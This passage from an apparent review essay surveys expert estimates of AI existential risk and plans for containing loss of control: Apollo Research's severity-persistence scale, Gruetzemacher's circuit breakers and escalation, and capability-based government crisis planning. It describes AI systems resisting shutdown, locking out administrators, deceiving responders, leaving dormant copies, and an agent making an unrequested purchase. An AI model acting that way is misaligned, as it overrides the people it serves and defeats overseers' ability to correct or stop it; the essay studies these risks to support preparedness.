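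Although the medians are similar, the researchers disagreed strongly. Nearly two-thirds of them gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, yet every scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (complete certainty).

The mean answers were 15–18% for each named scenario. If those means were right, completely ruling out one scenario would remove less than a fifth of the existential risk from AI. Ruling out all five would leave the "other" scenarios, most of which nobody had described in public. This favours measures that help in many scenarios, but only weakly, because the respondents disagreed so much that the means may not match anyone's considered view.

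The survey is more than six years old, and 69% of its respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Later surveys have asked different questions. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked respondents for the main misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that the danger comes from rogue AI instead of slow harm to society, and another named the belief that catastrophe is impossible.

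The nearest recent equivalent is a question in the Delphi study that let each expert choose three top concerns for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. The answers are not directly comparable with those from 2020 because the question covers harm of any size, but specialists' worries are still widely spread. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts do not agree on how likely loss of control is.

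### What containment could add

The Delphi figures combine prevention and containment. A lower chance of a million deaths could mean that fewer attacks happen or that people stop them sooner. The formula that Sienicki and Sienicki use for existential risk separates the two.

As people get better at handling sudden disasters, gradual disempowerment becomes a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose, as before, that catastrophes that become permanent account for a 2% existential risk and gradual disempowerment adds 1%. If precautions halve the chance of a catastrophe and emergency plans halve the chance that it becomes permanent, the 2% falls to 0.5%. Emergency plans would not reduce the 1%, which would then make up two-thirds of the total.

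### Degrees of lost control

Loss of control has received the most detailed work on containment. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), places such events on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI from doing anything more and by stopping the process it has already started. An AI that locked staff out of a hospital's computers might do little further damage once engineers had removed it, but switching off an AI that had helped to release a dangerous virus would not stop the epidemic.

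The mildest degree of loss of control is deviation, which causes limited harm and is easy to stop. Stix and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at enormous cost. In one scenario, an AI shuts administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, but recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

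To draw the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the economic cost. They classed eight as bounded loss of control and four as strict, and the least costly would cost about $30 billion. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted figure from an American assessment of national emergencies. Since no scenario fell below that line, they concluded that deviations should not count as loss of control.

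By this standard, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was a deviation unless it cost far more than anyone has reported. The label should not be too reassuring, because Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early signs of worse to come, and that people may not be able to tell when they lost control until long afterwards.

Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same economic cost for both axes, and all 12 scenarios lie on one diagonal line. The axes therefore cannot distinguish a brief but ruinous event from a less costly one that nobody can reverse, although the first calls for help with rebuilding and the second for prevention. The bounded category is also extremely wide. The top of the scale is a loss of $550 trillion, nearly 400,000 times the lower boundary. Stix and colleagues call cost an imperfect measure and expect later research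 to divide the category further.

They also doubt that better alignment would make containment unnecessary. Even a well-aligned system could malfunction, which could be disastrous if it controlled enough of what people depend on. They therefore want emergency plans that are easy to activate, as well as tests, monitoring and limits on what AI can do.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, first distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. If it would be impossible, no response will help, and only work done beforehand is useful. He then divides the extremely costly cases by whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental.

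In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control, while in an accidental one, people lose control because of how AI systems interact or how much people rely on them. The Singapore Consensus similarly distinguishes between AI undermining control and people passively giving it up.

For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic, quick to act and easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings leave the safe range. These devices work because the trouble usually stops once they break the connection between the parts. An adversary would adapt, so adversarial cases call for escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly harsh steps and keep each one in place until they confirm the threat is gone. The severity of the incident determines how far either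 response goes.

| Class | Adversarial: escalation | Accidental: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little effect on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, joint international action | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing national networks, controls on computing power |
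| 2: widespread shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns and separation of infrastructure across borders |

The most severe measures could themselves be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, so he would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. He considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable at this level because of false alarms. An automatic switch that tripped by mistake on one day in 10,000 would do so about once every 27 years. That rate would be tolerable for halting a stock exchange, but not for cutting off a country's electricity for weeks.

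After containing an AI, responders also have to remove it before they restore normal service, because it may still be running or may have left dormant copies that start up when restrictions ease. Removal is much harder in adversarial cases, since the AI may try to deceive or persuade the people removing it. Replacing the affected networks and computers would make removal almost certain, but Gruetzemacher doubts that people would accept the cost unless the disaster had nearly destroyed them.

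The plan depends on a correct diagnosis, which may be hard to make quickly. Gruetzemacher describes accidents in which many AI systems fall into a pattern that looks like a deliberate attack. If officials mistook such an accident for an attack, they might keep hospitals and shops offline long after it was safe to reconnect them. Mistaking an attack for an accident would be worse, because they might reset a circuit breaker while a hostile system was waiting for that. Gruetzemacher's plan doesn't cover detection or verification, although he calls both crucial.

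Gradual disempowerment fits the scheme badly. Gruetzemacher classes it as accidental, which would make circuit breakers the remedy. But only a sudden change triggers a circuit breaker, and a decline that takes decades may never include one. By the time anybody wanted to shut AI off, the economy might depend on it so heavily that doing so would cause a disaster.

### Making control recoverable

A case falls into Gruetzemacher's "impossible" category because of the balance of power between people and machines, which people can influence in advance. This category is not the same as strict loss of control. People could survive in comfort and still have no way to regain control, but Stix and colleagues leave this case out because human disempowerment is too uncertain for their method.

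Gruetzemacher therefore proposes measures that would make defence extremely costly where it would otherwise be impossible. Robots and other autonomous machines could have hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation, and power stations could have physical switches that only people can operate. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence cannot get round, so that defenders do not have to outsmart it. They might also discourage an AI from attempting a takeover, because it could not be confident of success.

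Gruetzemacher also wants society to be able to survive the shutdown itself. Stocks of food, reliable supplies of medicine and backup power would reduce the harm, and leaders who expected less harm would be more willing to act in time. Most of these preparations would also be useful in a war or a natural disaster, which makes them easier to justify to people who doubt that AI will escape control. He considers them politically easier than slowing AI development. This is plausible for food stocks, but less so for hardware controls that manufacturers would have to build into every robot.

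### What a government would need in a crisis

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published in August 2026, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for those ranked highest. The Delphi study provides this kind of ranking. Influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, and they failed against COVID-19. The researchers propose that governments instead identify the abilities they would need in many different crises.

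They tried this on four classes of scenario, using three axes for each. Where several scenarios had the same position on every axis, they used the most severe. The last column of the table shows the gap they found between the abilities the scenarios required and those a competent government could improvise in time.

| Scenario class | Axes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI concentrated or spread out; harm tangible or intangible; AI has improved itself or not | 62% |
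| Power concentration | Outcome intended or not; user authorised or not; AI acts alone or with human approval | 57% |
| Biological | Outcome intended or not; user authorised or not; AI concentrated or spread out | 38% |
| Cyber | Outcome intended or not; AI concentrated or spread out; AI acts alone or with human approval | 36% |

Mengesha and colleagues defined a government capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing AI systems already in use. They listed 65 and rated 13. For each scenario, they judged whether it created a need for the capability, whether a government could use the capability without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do.

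Responses to biological and cyber crises could draw more on existing institutions. Loss of control was the most demanding class, and some of its scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities. If all 12 are indispensable, a government that has 11 may be no safer than one that has none. If each of the 12 independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 28%, and making one of them perfect raises it only to 31%. A response that needs three such capabilities would succeed 73% of the time.

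The count of 12 may make the problem look more scattered than it is. Under the rating rules, a capability is also necessary if other essential measures depend on it. Detecting a runaway system, for example, would count as necessary if nobody could contain the system without detecting it. Some of the 12 may therefore be dependent steps in one process that a single well-equipped agency could manage.

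At the other extreme, no capability was indispensable in one scenario, which was about winning the race to advanced AI. The researchers suggest that their list of capabilities may be incomplete, or that the scenario may not be an emergency that a rapid response could solve. If the second explanation is right, the government would have to act before the race was won.

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked among the most useful capabilities under nearly every strategy the researchers tried, including one that avoids measures with harmful side effects. But coordination could rarely change the course of a crisis. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed AI in 32%. They recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis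 and check their contacts with developers and allies now. Both steps are cheap, and neither requires agreement on which crisis is most likely.

Companies' capability thresholds do not fill this gap, because they specify what the developer will do but not what the government will do. Reporting laws have a similar weakness. The European Union has required serious AI incidents to be reported since August 2, 2026, but a report helps only if the official who receives it has the power and means to act.

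### Why axes may guide planners better than labels

Mengesha and colleagues found that the capabilities needed varied about as much within a class as between classes. A label helps a planner if the scenarios under it call for similar responses. Otherwise, a minister who hears that the country faces a "loss of control" learns little about what to send. It may be more useful to know whether the AI is running in one data centre or on thousands of machines, since officials could isolate a single building but not every machine. This distinction is one of the axes, and it also matters in a cyberattack.

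The finding that labels leave much of the variation unexplained only indirectly supports using axes instead, because the axes may not explain it either. Some of the variation could come from details that no axis records, or from inconsistent ratings. The researchers also chose scenarios to be as different as possible within each class, so they partly built in the variation they found. Labels still predicted how much a government could improvise. A planner might use the label to decide how early to start preparing and the axes to decide what to prepare.

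The data are too thin to settle the matter. The 13 capabilities are a fifth of the list, and each had at most two ratings, which came from the research team rather than outside experts. The number of scenarios appears as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The team did not rate the severity of the cyber scenarios and assumed a generally competent government without checking what any real government could do. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the specific rankings tentative and offer them mainly to show how the method works.

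A larger study could test the axes directly. Intent and concentration are each an axis for three of the four classes. Independent experts could compare the response capabilities needed for two pairs of scenarios, one made up of a biological and a cyber scenario with the same positions on both axes, and the other of two biological scenarios with opposite positions. If the first pair needed more similar capabilities than the second, governments would have good reason to organise their plans around the axes. The familiar labels would be a better basis for planning if the two biological scenarios were more alike in what they needed.
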